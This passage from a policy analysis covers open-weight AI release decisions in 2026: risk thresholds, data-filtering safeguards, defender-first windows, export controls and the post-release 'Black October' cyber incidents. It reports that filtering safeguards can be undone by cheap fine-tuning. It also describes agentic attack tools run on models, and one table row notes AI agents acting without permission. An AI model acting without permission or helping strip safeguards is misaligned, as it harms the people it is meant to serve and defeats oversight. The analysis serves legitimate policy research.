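Tse and colleagues' argument for a lower threshold is sound, but a developer could count the same danger twice. If it has already tested a copy fine-tuned for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, the score includes much of the dangerous capability an attacker could add. Lowering the threshold to account for that capability again would restrict models that are safe enough. The developer should still allow for the loss of monitoring after publication and for better tools that appear later. Tse and colleagues also advise repeating the affected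 tests whenever the training data, training methods, tools or form of release change materially.

### How relative thresholds drift

Comparing each model with those already public avoids blaming a developer for dangers that exist anyway. But every release then becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 5% to the current risk. After n releases that each add the full 5%:

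total risk = starting risk × 1.05^n

After fourteen releases, the total is 1.98 times the starting level, even though every developer followed the rule. Reflection AI's comparison alone included 13 open-weight models, so fourteen releases may not take long.

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose five companies are about to publish equivalent models. Each can truthfully say that its own release will add very little, because the other four will soon be available. For each company, s is close to 1, p* is above 100%, and publishing looks right. A government that could restrict all five would use a much lower s, and its p* might be 5%. The companies and the government can disagree even if they use the same formula and evidence, because each company controls only its own release, while the government could restrict all five.

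Tse and colleagues decide how much scrutiny an open-weight release needs by comparing it with the best closed models. Releases that exceed them get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. Those about level with them get standard tests, and those well below get lighter checks. This directs effort to the strongest releases, but as closed models improve, the same open model would qualify for lighter checks without becoming any safer. The best closed models are also a misleading baseline if their safeguards work, because the safeguards keep most people who would misuse the models from using their dangerous capabilities.

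Tse and colleagues recognise that small risks can add up, and they ask developers to review the threshold periodically. Measuring the total increase in risk from a fixed date would be a firmer protection. For example, a government could allow each release to raise risk by up to 5%, but cap the total at 25% above the level on 1 January 2027. Four releases that each raised risk by 5% would bring the total increase to 22%, which is within the cap, but a fifth would bring it to 28%, which exceeds it.

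The fifth developer could reasonably complain that its model was no worse than the other four. A government could reduce the unfairness by restricting models based on what they can do rather than who publishes first, but it would then have to choose a fixed capability level. It should also allow more releases as defences improve, since better screening of DNA orders or faster software updates could reduce the total risk from models already in circulation and leave room under the cap.

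### The levels developers have set

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most of the frameworks describe dangerous capabilities in words, without giving a test score.

Anthropic's thresholds are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, was more directly about release, because Meta was then publishing the weights of its leading models. The table compares Anthropic's, Meta's and OpenAI's levels with the November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues and with the levels at which Greenblatt would consider open release harmful.

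| Source | Level | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making and deploying weapons of mass destruction | Stronger safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Development of novel biological or chemical weapons; AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of AI progress | Assessment in its risk reports |
| OpenAI | "High": meaningful help to novices in creating known biological threats | Safeguards before deployment |
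| Meta, 2025 | "High": significant help towards a catastrophic attack | No release |
| Meta, 2025 | "Critical": the model would uniquely enable such an attack | Development stops |
| Tse and colleagues | Yellow zone: risk tolerable only with protective measures | Restricted or staged release |
| Tse and colleagues | Red zone: the model crosses a red line for a particular danger | Release suspended |
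| Greenblatt | AI algorithms improve about 1.5 times as fast; the model can copy itself and survive; probably also major help with research on new bioweapons | Open release probably harmful |

Greenblatt sets higher thresholds for known weapons than Anthropic and OpenAI do because he would accept deaths from misuse to reduce the danger of AI taking control. A reader who would not accept that tradeoff has no reason to use his higher thresholds for biological misuse.

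When a closed model has a dangerous capability, Anthropic and OpenAI can add filters and monitoring. Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights can use these companies' definitions of a dangerous capability, but needs a different rule for what to do when a model has one.

Tse and colleagues wrote specifically for open weights, and took their red lines for biology, hacking and other dangers from an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. To decide how much margin an open release needs, they consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society can withstand the harm. They recommend judging these factors together instead of testing each one separately. The threshold can then rise as defences improve, but two developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and an outsider would struggle to show that either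 was wrong. Z.ai helped write the framework, which applies to its own models.

Experience with closed models suggests that even a carefully written threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic had hoped that setting capability thresholds in advance would make it clear when the whole industry should act. It later acknowledged a "zone of ambiguity", according to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*.

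Companies can also change their thresholds. In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. Some revisions clarify a threshold or cover a new danger. In March 2025, for instance, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states' weapons programmes.

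Greenblatt thinks a company may reasonably weaken a commitment if it publicly explains why and discusses the real drawbacks, though he considers such an explanation unlikely. For open weights, the company should make and explain any such change before it has a particular model to release, because otherwise it can move the threshold just far enough to allow that release.

Outsiders also need to see the test results. Özcan and colleagues found that Meta had published the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without publishing an assessment of them against its own framework. The framework did not commit the company to disclosing one. Nobody outside Meta could therefore check whether those models were below its threshold for withholding release.

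## Choosing the restriction once the threshold is reached

A developer whose model has crossed a threshold does not have to choose between publishing the weights and locking them away for good. It can publish a weakened version, or give the model to selected defenders first. Each option keeps some of the benefit of open weights and leaves some of the harm:

value of an option = benefit it keeps − harm it leaves

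Suppose publishing the full model would bring $50 billion a year more in benefits than hosted access, and $80 billion more in expected harm. Publishing it would then be $30 billion a year worse than hosted access. Publishing a weakened version that kept $45 billion of the added benefit and $32 billion of the added harm would be $13 billion better than hosted access, so it would be the best of the three options even though it leaves two fifths of the added harm.

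The table lists five responses, roughly from the cheapest and easiest to undo to the most expensive and hardest.

| Response | Main cost | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-release audit | Days or weeks of delay | The testers finish |
| Filtering of training data | Some lost knowledge that legitimate users want | Someone trains the knowledge back in |
| Defender-first window | Weeks or months without public access | A set date or milestone arrives |
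| Hosted access only | The whole benefit of open weights | The developer publishes |
| Legal limit on publication | The same, for every developer it covers | The law expires, or legislators repeal it |

Filtering training data costs little, but a developer has to choose it before training, when nobody can yet test whether the model will reach the threshold. A developer that has already finished a dangerous model would have to retrain it on filtered data, so filtering is a precaution for the next model.

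### Audits before release

The UK AI Security Institute judged in 2025 that full-access audits and careful selection of training data were two of the most important techniques for managing open-weight models. In a full-access audit, testers have the model's weights, so they can fine-tune it for misuse, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

An audit mainly protects against surprises, such as GLM-5.3's unplanned improvement at building exploits. The developer loses time and has to trust outsiders with its most valuable files. The audit fails if the testers miss a capability or the developer ignores what they find.

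A late audit is worth much less. The UK AI Security Institute notes that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, and that a developer can speed its disappearance by offering a safer replacement. But Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 showed 410,074 downloads in one month and 37 compressed versions made by other people. Many of those downloads were probably repeats or automated, but even a small fraction of them would leave far too many copies to recall.

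### Filtering the training data

A model that never learned about dangerous pathogens should be harder to misuse than one trained not to discuss them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

The researchers searched the text for words associated with dangerous biology and flagged any document with at least two of them. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. Under the weaker filter, a small language model rechecked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept the harmless ones, so the filter removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents. The rechecking used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

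The filtered models scored no better than chance on the harder of two sets of questions about dual-use biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of biology papers over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards the researchers had added after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles containing no biology quickly weakened circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

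The filter did not stop models from using dangerous information supplied to them. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models did well. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. The researchers point out that a person who can find the text could also read it without the model, but this is less reassuring when that person is a novice, who may need a model to explain it.

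A filter that holds out ten times as long may still cost an attacker very little to undo. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with suitable data could undo the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100 of computing. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute worked on both studies, so the estimate does not come from a rival group. The attacker would also need some skill in machine learning, but people without that skill could then download the modified model.

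Maiwald and colleagues experimented on models that predict the properties of proteins. Biologists use these models and usually publish them with open weights. The team removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. As intended, the largest filtered model got worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but not at predicting how they affect other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored its performance on viral proteins for about $47 to $79.

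The damage also varied between virus families. Across 31 tests on viral proteins, filtering lowered the correlation between the largest model's predictions and laboratory measurements by an average of 0.124, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A filter that works well on average can therefore still fail on the virus of greatest concern.

Three other studies have tried to improve on *Deep Ignorance*. Two of them used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

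Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data, which damaged knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about a 30th. These figures measure how much the model failed to learn, not the resources an attacker would need to teach it. Against fine-tuning attacks, filtering was about ten times as robust as a leading method for removing knowledge after training.

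While training a model on text with medical documents filtered out, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also periodically trained it to get worse at predicting those documents. At about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million with filtering alone. This 20-fold improvement grew with model size, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used to train the model, so the attack still required very little additional training.

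*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a way to restrict a model that takes less away from legitimate users. Specialist knowledge, such as virology or cybersecurity, is stored in separate modules that a developer can delete before publication. A single training run can therefore produce a restricted model for the public and a full one for vetted researchers. The restricted model resisted fine-tuning attacks about as well as a model trained on filtered data, though the attacks used only about half a million tokens.

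These models are all far smaller than GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters. Filtering seems to become more effective as models grow, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that larger models may also learn more from whatever the filter misses. It adds that one form of filtering was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that filtering works better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics.

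Filtering pretraining data suits biology better than hacking. Much of what a novice lacks in biology is written knowledge, which a developer can remove from the data. Attackers and defenders need nearly the same knowledge of software, so removing it would ruin the model for programmers. GLM-5.3 also gained its skill at building exploits through practice after pretraining, so filtering would probably have done little to prevent this.

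Filtering is worth doing for a biology-capable model because it costs little and stops people who would use the model without modifying it. Developers should not rely on filtering to justify releasing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous, unless they have paid someone to try to undo it and the attempt failed.

### Two defender-first windows

In a defender-first window, selected defenders get a model before its public release so they can protect themselves. In 2026, Anthropic and Z.ai gave defenders early access to models that were good at hacking.

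| | Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 7 April | 14 August |
| Early users | About 50 partners by late May | Vetted security partners |
| Stated purpose | Finding and fixing flaws in important software | Safety tests and stronger safeguards |
| End | No date set in advance | Weights published on 28 August |

Anthropic never published the weights of its model, Claude Mythos Preview. But much of the defenders' head start ended 143 days after Glasswing began, when Z.ai published a model nearly as good at building exploits.

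Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Billions of people use software made by these organisations, so a fix from one of them can protect many others. A small hospital with outdated equipment was not on the list and had to wait for its suppliers.

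Z.ai restricted the most sensitive exploit features to its partners. Axios reported that it also let open-source maintainers have a GLM model scan their code. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, said that to his knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights.

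Commey's Proposition 5 gives the chance that such a window works. A defender given early access finishes putting protection in place at an average rate μ per year. A sophisticated attacker finds a substitute at a rate λ, and the developer publishes after τ years. The defender has to finish before either of the other two events:

chance that the defender finishes first = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

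The first factor is the chance that the defender would finish before the attacker if the window never closed. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before it closes. Suppose protection takes three months on average, so μ is 4 per year, and attackers find substitutes at Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 per year. The first factor is then 4/4.95, or 0.81. For a two-week window, the second factor is 0.17, so the chance of success is about 14%. For a five-month window, the chance of success is about 71%.

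| Average time to put protection in place | Two weeks | Five months | No public release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month (μ = 12) | 36% | 92% | 93% |
| 3 months (μ = 4) | 14% | 71% | 81% |
| 4.8 months (μ = 2.5, Commey's baseline) | 9% | 55% | 72% |
| 12 months (μ = 1) | 4% | 29% | 51% |

Early results from Glasswing suggest that μ may be low. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reported that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch the flaws the partners had found. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. The update came only six weeks after the project started, so a low number of patches was to be expected, but users remain exposed to the flaws until they are patched. Anthropic later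 said, in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, that it would shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes to users.

The two-week delay was too short for most defenders to patch much, whatever the exact patching rates, so calling it a head start for them would be an overstatement. It was long enough for some useful tests, and Z.ai said testing was the reason for the delay.

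The formula treats each defender's work as a single job that is either finished or not, and it leaves out faulty fixes and the risk that an early user leaks the model. The attackers' rate is also a guess. Commey recommends ending a window when defenders reach concrete milestones, such as having tested patches for the software that critical services depend on. This is better than setting a date in advance, but it only works while the developer controls when the capability becomes public, which Anthropic did not in August.

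An early-access window for defenders burdens everyone it excludes, including researchers and small companies that would have used the model for harmless work. It also does little against biological misuse, where defenders have less use for the model.

### Hosted access only

Hosted access is the strongest restriction a company can impose by itself, and the easiest for it to lift. The developer keeps the controls it would lose by publishing the weights, and can decide who gets the most dangerous features. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models most capable of building exploits.

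Restricting the weights burdens people who need their own copy, such as Hugging Face's response team after the break-in. If a provider offered such responders emergency access, it would need to guard against abuse. Commey proposes permission tied to one incident, a separate workspace, records nobody can secretly alter, and a review afterwards. Attackers would still try to steal the responders' credentials.

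Hosted access fails when someone steals the weights or bypasses the safeguards, and developers sometimes do not know that this has happened. For a model that could help amateurs cause a pandemic, hosted access is still the right choice if nobody else has published an equivalent, because the other responses prevent too little of the harm. For a model that finds software flaws, the developer should review the restriction every few months, because withholding the weights also delays defenders.

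### Licences and state laws

A developer can attach conditions to published weights, but only people who care about being sued will follow them. Accounts of GLM-5.3's licence conflict. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes it as the MIT licence, which has almost no conditions. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in August 2026 that Z.ai had written its own licence, which requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service. Neither licence would impose any conditions on a criminal running the model on a rented server.

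California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover the largest AI developers' open-weight and closed models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028.

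These duties make it harder for a large developer to publish a dangerous model without outsiders knowing what tests it ran, but they don't ban publication. They also fit open weights imperfectly. A company can report an incident on its own service within 72 hours, but it may never learn what someone did with a downloaded copy. An annual audit could miss a model that the company trains and publishes between two visits. A small developer can release a capable model without reaching the revenue limit.

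### Export controls

An export control requires a government licence to send certain goods or technology abroad, or to share them with foreign nationals at home. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export control order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to a model instead of the chips used to train models. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any company could download and run, regardless of borders.

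Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The table shows what these controls can plausibly reach and what they can't.

| Target | Can US export controls reach it? |
| --- | --- |
| A closed model hosted by an American company | Yes, as the June order demonstrated |
| Unpublished weights held by an American company | Yes |
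| Advanced chips for training future models | Partly, since some chips still reach China legally |
| Weights that a foreign company publishes abroad | No |
| Copies that people have already downloaded | No |

An American company's plan to publish new weights is the difficult case. Foreigners can download anything on a public website, so a control on exporting the weights would in effect forbid publishing them at home too. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule avoided this by controlling the weights of some closed models but excluding published ones, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out. Four months later, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. An article in Just Security argues that controls on open models would be porous and could disrupt innovation, and that it would be better to match the form of release to each model's risk.

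Chip controls act much earlier and may slow the training of future substitutes, but as Commey notes, they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. The United States also loosened these controls in January 2026, when it began reviewing exports of H200-class chips to eligible Chinese buyers case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

### How China balances openness and control

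China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Webster infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since all three were released.

A ban on open weights would sacrifice much of what China gains from them. Open weights put Chinese technology into products around the world and challenge American companies' prices. They also attract investors and talent to young firms, which have too few chips to serve many customers while training their next models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's strategy of giving the weights away, selling services around them, and benefiting from customers' dependence to Huawei's strategy in telecommunications.

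China regulates AI services within its borders. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must follow rules on content, personal data and labelling, and some must pass a security assessment. But the 2023 rules do not cover research or internal use, and the rules give officials no power over copies of a model abroad.

Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will lead to restrictions on open weights, because the government already monitors domestic networks closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) in July that China might make "the same calculation as the US" as open models approached Mythos's level of danger. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 the following month, so either the government had not yet made that calculation or it had decided the benefits were worth the risk.

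Chinese officials may still be open to persuasion, and evidence about risks to China would probably do more than another American order. They have no reason to help protect American companies' profits, but a model that can be used to attack banks in Seoul can also be used against banks in Shanghai.

### When others publish

One country's restriction delays attackers only until someone elsewhere publishes an equivalent model. In Commey's model, the rates of separate routes to a substitute add up. If foreign developers open a new route with an average wait of six months, or a rate of 2 a year, the attackers' total rate rises from 0.95 to 2.95 a year and their average wait falls from about 13 months to four. If protection takes three months on average, the chance of completing it within a five-month window and before attackers get a substitute falls from 71% to 54%.

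A restriction may still be worthwhile for the months it buys. It makes least sense against a state that already has an equivalent model, since withholding another changes nothing for that state and may deprive defenders of a tool. Commey compares publication with safeguards and continued restriction in this case. Publication is better when:

yearly benefits + yearly harm that defenders prevent − yearly misuse by opportunists > ρ × one-time loss from irreversibility

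Here ρ is his discount rate of 35% a year. Suppose, in made-up units, that the benefits are 3, the prevented harm 2, the added misuse 4 and the one-time loss 2. The left side is then 1 and the right side 0.7, so publication is slightly better. If misuse rises to 5, the left side falls to 0 and restriction is better. A government that has lost the race against a foreign state may still have good reason to keep a model from opportunists, but only if they cannot download the foreign state's model.

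If users can get similar models from abroad, a restriction mostly burdens the country that imposes it. Its developers lose customers, and its users switch to foreign models that its authorities cannot inspect before release. A government in that position would do better to seek a shared testing rule with the other countries whose companies release models near the frontier, and to fund defences that work against misuse of any model.

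### Defences outside the model

Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order DNA. The supplier can check the order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify who is buying. This screening works the same way whether the customer used an American model, a Chinese one or a textbook. It burdens suppliers and delays biologists whose orders look suspicious.

Righetti's estimate of deaths from bioterrorism multiplies the share of capable people who get past practical obstacles by the other factors. Halving that share would therefore halve the expected deaths, including those from models not yet released.

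Screening DNA orders fails if some suppliers don't take part, because a misuser needs only one that doesn't screen. A customer can also split an order among several companies so that no single piece looks dangerous, or buy a benchtop machine that makes DNA. A law covering all suppliers and machines would close more of these gaps than a voluntary scheme. Because it wouldn't restrict open models, it is also one of the few measures that both supporters and opponents of open weights could accept.

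For software, the equivalent is faster patching. If defenders cut the average time to put protection in place from three months to one month, the chance that a two-week window works rises from 14% to 36%. Doubling the window to four weeks instead would raise it only to about 26%. Faster patching also keeps helping after the window closes and when the next model arrives.

AI can generate far more reports of software flaws than software companies and the often unpaid maintainers of open-source projects can check. On 14 July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run with private companies. It receives reports of flaws found with AI, verifies and ranks them, and passes them to the defenders responsible. According to Commey, the announcement said the clearinghouse had begun taking in and ranking reports, but gave no figures for how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

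## Checking the decision against what happens after release

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August 2026. On 6 October, 39 days later, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Claude Mythos had accidentally become an open-weight model in April. By the end of October he was less confident. The absence of a disaster after a model's release is stronger evidence that the danger was exaggerated if the expected harm would occur often and someone would notice it.

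### How much to learn from a quiet period

Suppose incidents happen independently, at a steady average rate. The likelihood of seeing none is then:

likelihood of silence = e^(−incidents per year × years observed)

If a dangerous release would cause 12 visible incidents a year, we should expect about two in two months, and the probability of seeing none is 0.14. If it would instead cause one catastrophe every two years, the probability of seeing none in two months is 0.92.

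| What the release would cause | Silence for two months | Six months | One year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 visible incidents a year | 0.14 | 0.002 | Below 0.001 |
| 12 incidents a year, a quarter of them visible | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| One catastrophe every two years | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Someone might think there is a 50% chance that a release is dangerous, and that a harmless release would cause no incidents. If they expected a dangerous release to cause 12 visible incidents a year, two months without any should lower their estimate from 50% to 12%. If only a quarter of those incidents would be visible, the estimate should fall to 38%. If the danger is a catastrophe every two years, it should fall only to 48%.

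As a rule of thumb, t years without a visible incident rule out, with about 95% confidence, only rates above 3/t visible incidents a year. Two months without one are therefore compatible with a rate as high as 18 a year.

Delays weaken the evidence further. Attackers need time to set up a new model, victims need time to notice a break-in, and investigators need time to publish. If all this takes six weeks, two months without reports provide less than three weeks of evidence, and the likelihood rises from 0.14 to about 0.54.

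For biological misuse, the absence of incidents is almost worthless as evidence. Righetti estimates the likelihood of ten years without a deliberately caused epidemic at 0.985 without AI that greatly helps amateurs and 0.90 with it, so a decade without one would barely distinguish the two cases. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem" and propose that analysts systematically imagine catastrophes that have not happened.

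### What happened in Black October

If GLM-5.3 caused 12 visible incidents a year, there would be a 28% chance of seeing none in Lambert's 39-day period. Seeing none would be mild evidence against frequent attacks, but attackers were already using ARTEX during that period, a tool that a developer had published on GitHub in July.

According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), an operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective. One AI agent divides the work into tasks, and others carry them out with security tools. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the operator has to connect one.

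On 21 September, an intruder broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a largely volunteer group that warns organisations about security flaws. YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026) reports that DIVD's monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the break-in, but nobody looked at it for more than seven hours. Investigators concluded that the intruder had probably used the AI tool ARTEX. The intruder had created an account with the tool's name in it.

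Many more cases became public in October, and some security experts began calling the month "Black October". The table separates the use of AI from the use of open-weight models.

| Event | Part played by AI | Link to open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break-in at DIVD, 21 September | The attacker probably used ARTEX | Unclear |
| Breaches at seven South Korean financial institutions, late September to early October | The attackers used ARTEX | Mainly DeepSeek v4.1-flash, with GLM-5.3 in support |
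| Attacks through the software company ConnectWise, reported 21 October | A group aligned with the Chinese state used ARTEX | Unclear |
| Two old flaws in PHP, together called php2shell | Researchers found the flaws with AI models | Unclear |
| Unauthorised actions by AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI | The agents acted without permission | None, since the models were closed |

PHP is the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had not yet seen anyone exploit the two flaws. *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) reports that five days later, CISA added them to its list of flaws under active attack and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix them. Defenders had little time, but attackers also exploited newly announced flaws before they had AI.

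Arghire (2026), in *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks*, reported that the group had targeted hundreds of organisations through ConnectWise. In several cases it gained privileged access to a victim's cloud systems in under three hours.

The South Korean breaches provide the clearest evidence about open models. The security company CrowdStrike recovered ARTEX settings and session histories from the attackers' own servers. Citing a Korean broadcaster, Vehent (2026) says in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* that the attackers mostly ran DeepSeek v4.1-flash, with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in supporting roles. They entered through services that returned a customer's record to anyone who supplied a valid identifier, a mistake security testers have been reporting for 20 years.

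Criminals use open-weight models, but these breaches are weak evidence that publishing GLM-5.3 made much difference. The attackers relied mainly on a cheaper, less capable model and did not need GLM-5.3's unusual skill at building exploits. The intruder in the DIVD case, however, used two previously unknown flaws in helpdesk software. If AI agents found those flaws by themselves, the case would be better evidence that more capable models are making attacks more dangerous.

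The attacks continued after October. In a report of 27 November, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said attackers were using tools like ARTEX in most current incidents. But these tools can also run on closed models. The agency also said existing security measures remained effective and results in real attacks were mixed.

The NCSC ran its own test with a copy of GLM-5.3 that had its safety restrictions removed. In the test, ARTEX took over a server running a two-month-old version of the code-management software GitLab in 35 minutes, at a computing cost of about €2. The 35 minutes exclude the time the tool spent trying to identify the GitLab version, which it struggled to do. The server was also isolated and had publicly known flaws.

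### Lambert's second thoughts

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote on 30 October that he largely stood by his earlier view but was nervous about it, and stressed that he is not a security expert. He no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. He also distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down.

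The reports from October and November fit the milder outcome better, but they cannot show that an open-weight Mythos would have been fine in April. Selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview for nearly five months when GLM-5.3 came out, whereas an April release would have given them no head start.

In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert had already treated the cyber risk as more serious than earlier fears about open models, contrasting it with the more hypothetical biological risks people had associated with GPT-4.

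### Which of April's warnings could fail

Lambert collected several warnings from the days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He had accused the leading open-weights critics of predicting that current open models would cripple the world's digital infrastructure, but the warnings he quotes are less definite.

Anthropic wrote on 7 April that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". That prediction was specific enough to test roughly, and GLM-5.3's release within five months supported it. Anthropic also wrote that the fallout "could be severe", which no outcome can refute because it is compatible with both a disaster and a year with little harm.

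The podcast host Rob Wiblin said on 10 April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos. GLM-5.3 comes close to meeting that condition, but he did not define a disaster in the passage Lambert quotes. People could therefore disagree about whether the bank breaches make his prediction correct or whether it required something like power cuts.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more concrete on 9 April. He wrote that Mythos would give attackers previously unknown flaws to exploit in "essentially all the software on Earth", and that the result would be chaos. Testers can check the claim about software, at least for a comparable model. In Epoch AI's study, GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox but failed against the complete Chrome browser, so its demonstrated abilities fall short of "essentially all" software. Mowshowitz gave no date or measure for the chaos.

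Lambert acknowledges that critics told him nobody had promised a true disaster. He replies that what matters is how people hear a warning. That is a fair complaint about public communication, particularly if exaggerated language influenced the government, but a forecast should be scored on what its author wrote. His own prediction that an open-weight Mythos would bring an "acceleration" rather than a "step change" is also hard to score without a number for either.

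### Stating expectations beforehand

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper et al., October 2026) examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to an attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work out how it could have happened. The paper makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur, and describes two hypothetical scenarios.

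People can score predictions about how an attack will occur only after an attack, so a year without one doesn't test them. To guide releases, a decision-maker also needs predictions about how often smaller incidents will occur, with a date for checking them.

*State of AI*, an annual report, predicted that an AI-related security incident would be severe enough for NATO or the United Nations to convene urgently, and discussed what would count as fulfilling the prediction. Without such criteria, the prediction would be too easy to fulfil, because the UN Security Council already holds scheduled debates on AI.

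Other writers expect different events. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many feared uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, reliable, adaptable technology. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects a cumulative effect rather than a revolution, with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. The programmer who blogs as antirez thinks the first serious AI incident will very likely happen inside a leading AI company and considers open-weight models the mildest of the risks.

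These expectations are partly compatible. Open-weight models are becoming cheap and easy to adapt, so terrorists who prefer simple technology may still use them. But the writers would expect different evidence. Antirez's view gains support if most serious incidents over the next two years begin inside AI companies, and loses support if most begin with downloaded models.

For a release like GLM-5.3, a testable prediction might have been: "Within six months of publication, investigators will publicly identify this model as the main one used in at least two intrusions that each cost the victim over $1 million." Someone who expects 12 such identifications a year should expect about six in that time. They would have a less than 2% chance of seeing none or only one, so that result would be a good reason to change their mind.

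### What to record when use is private

NTIA advised the US government to monitor open models, but the developer of a closed model can see much more of how its model is used. Vehent points out that earlier successes against AI misuse depended on the provider. For example, Microsoft and OpenAI disabled accounts belonging to five state-linked groups in 2024, and Anthropic shut down a largely autonomous Chinese espionage campaign.

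No provider can do this for downloaded weights, but other people can still observe some of the misuse.

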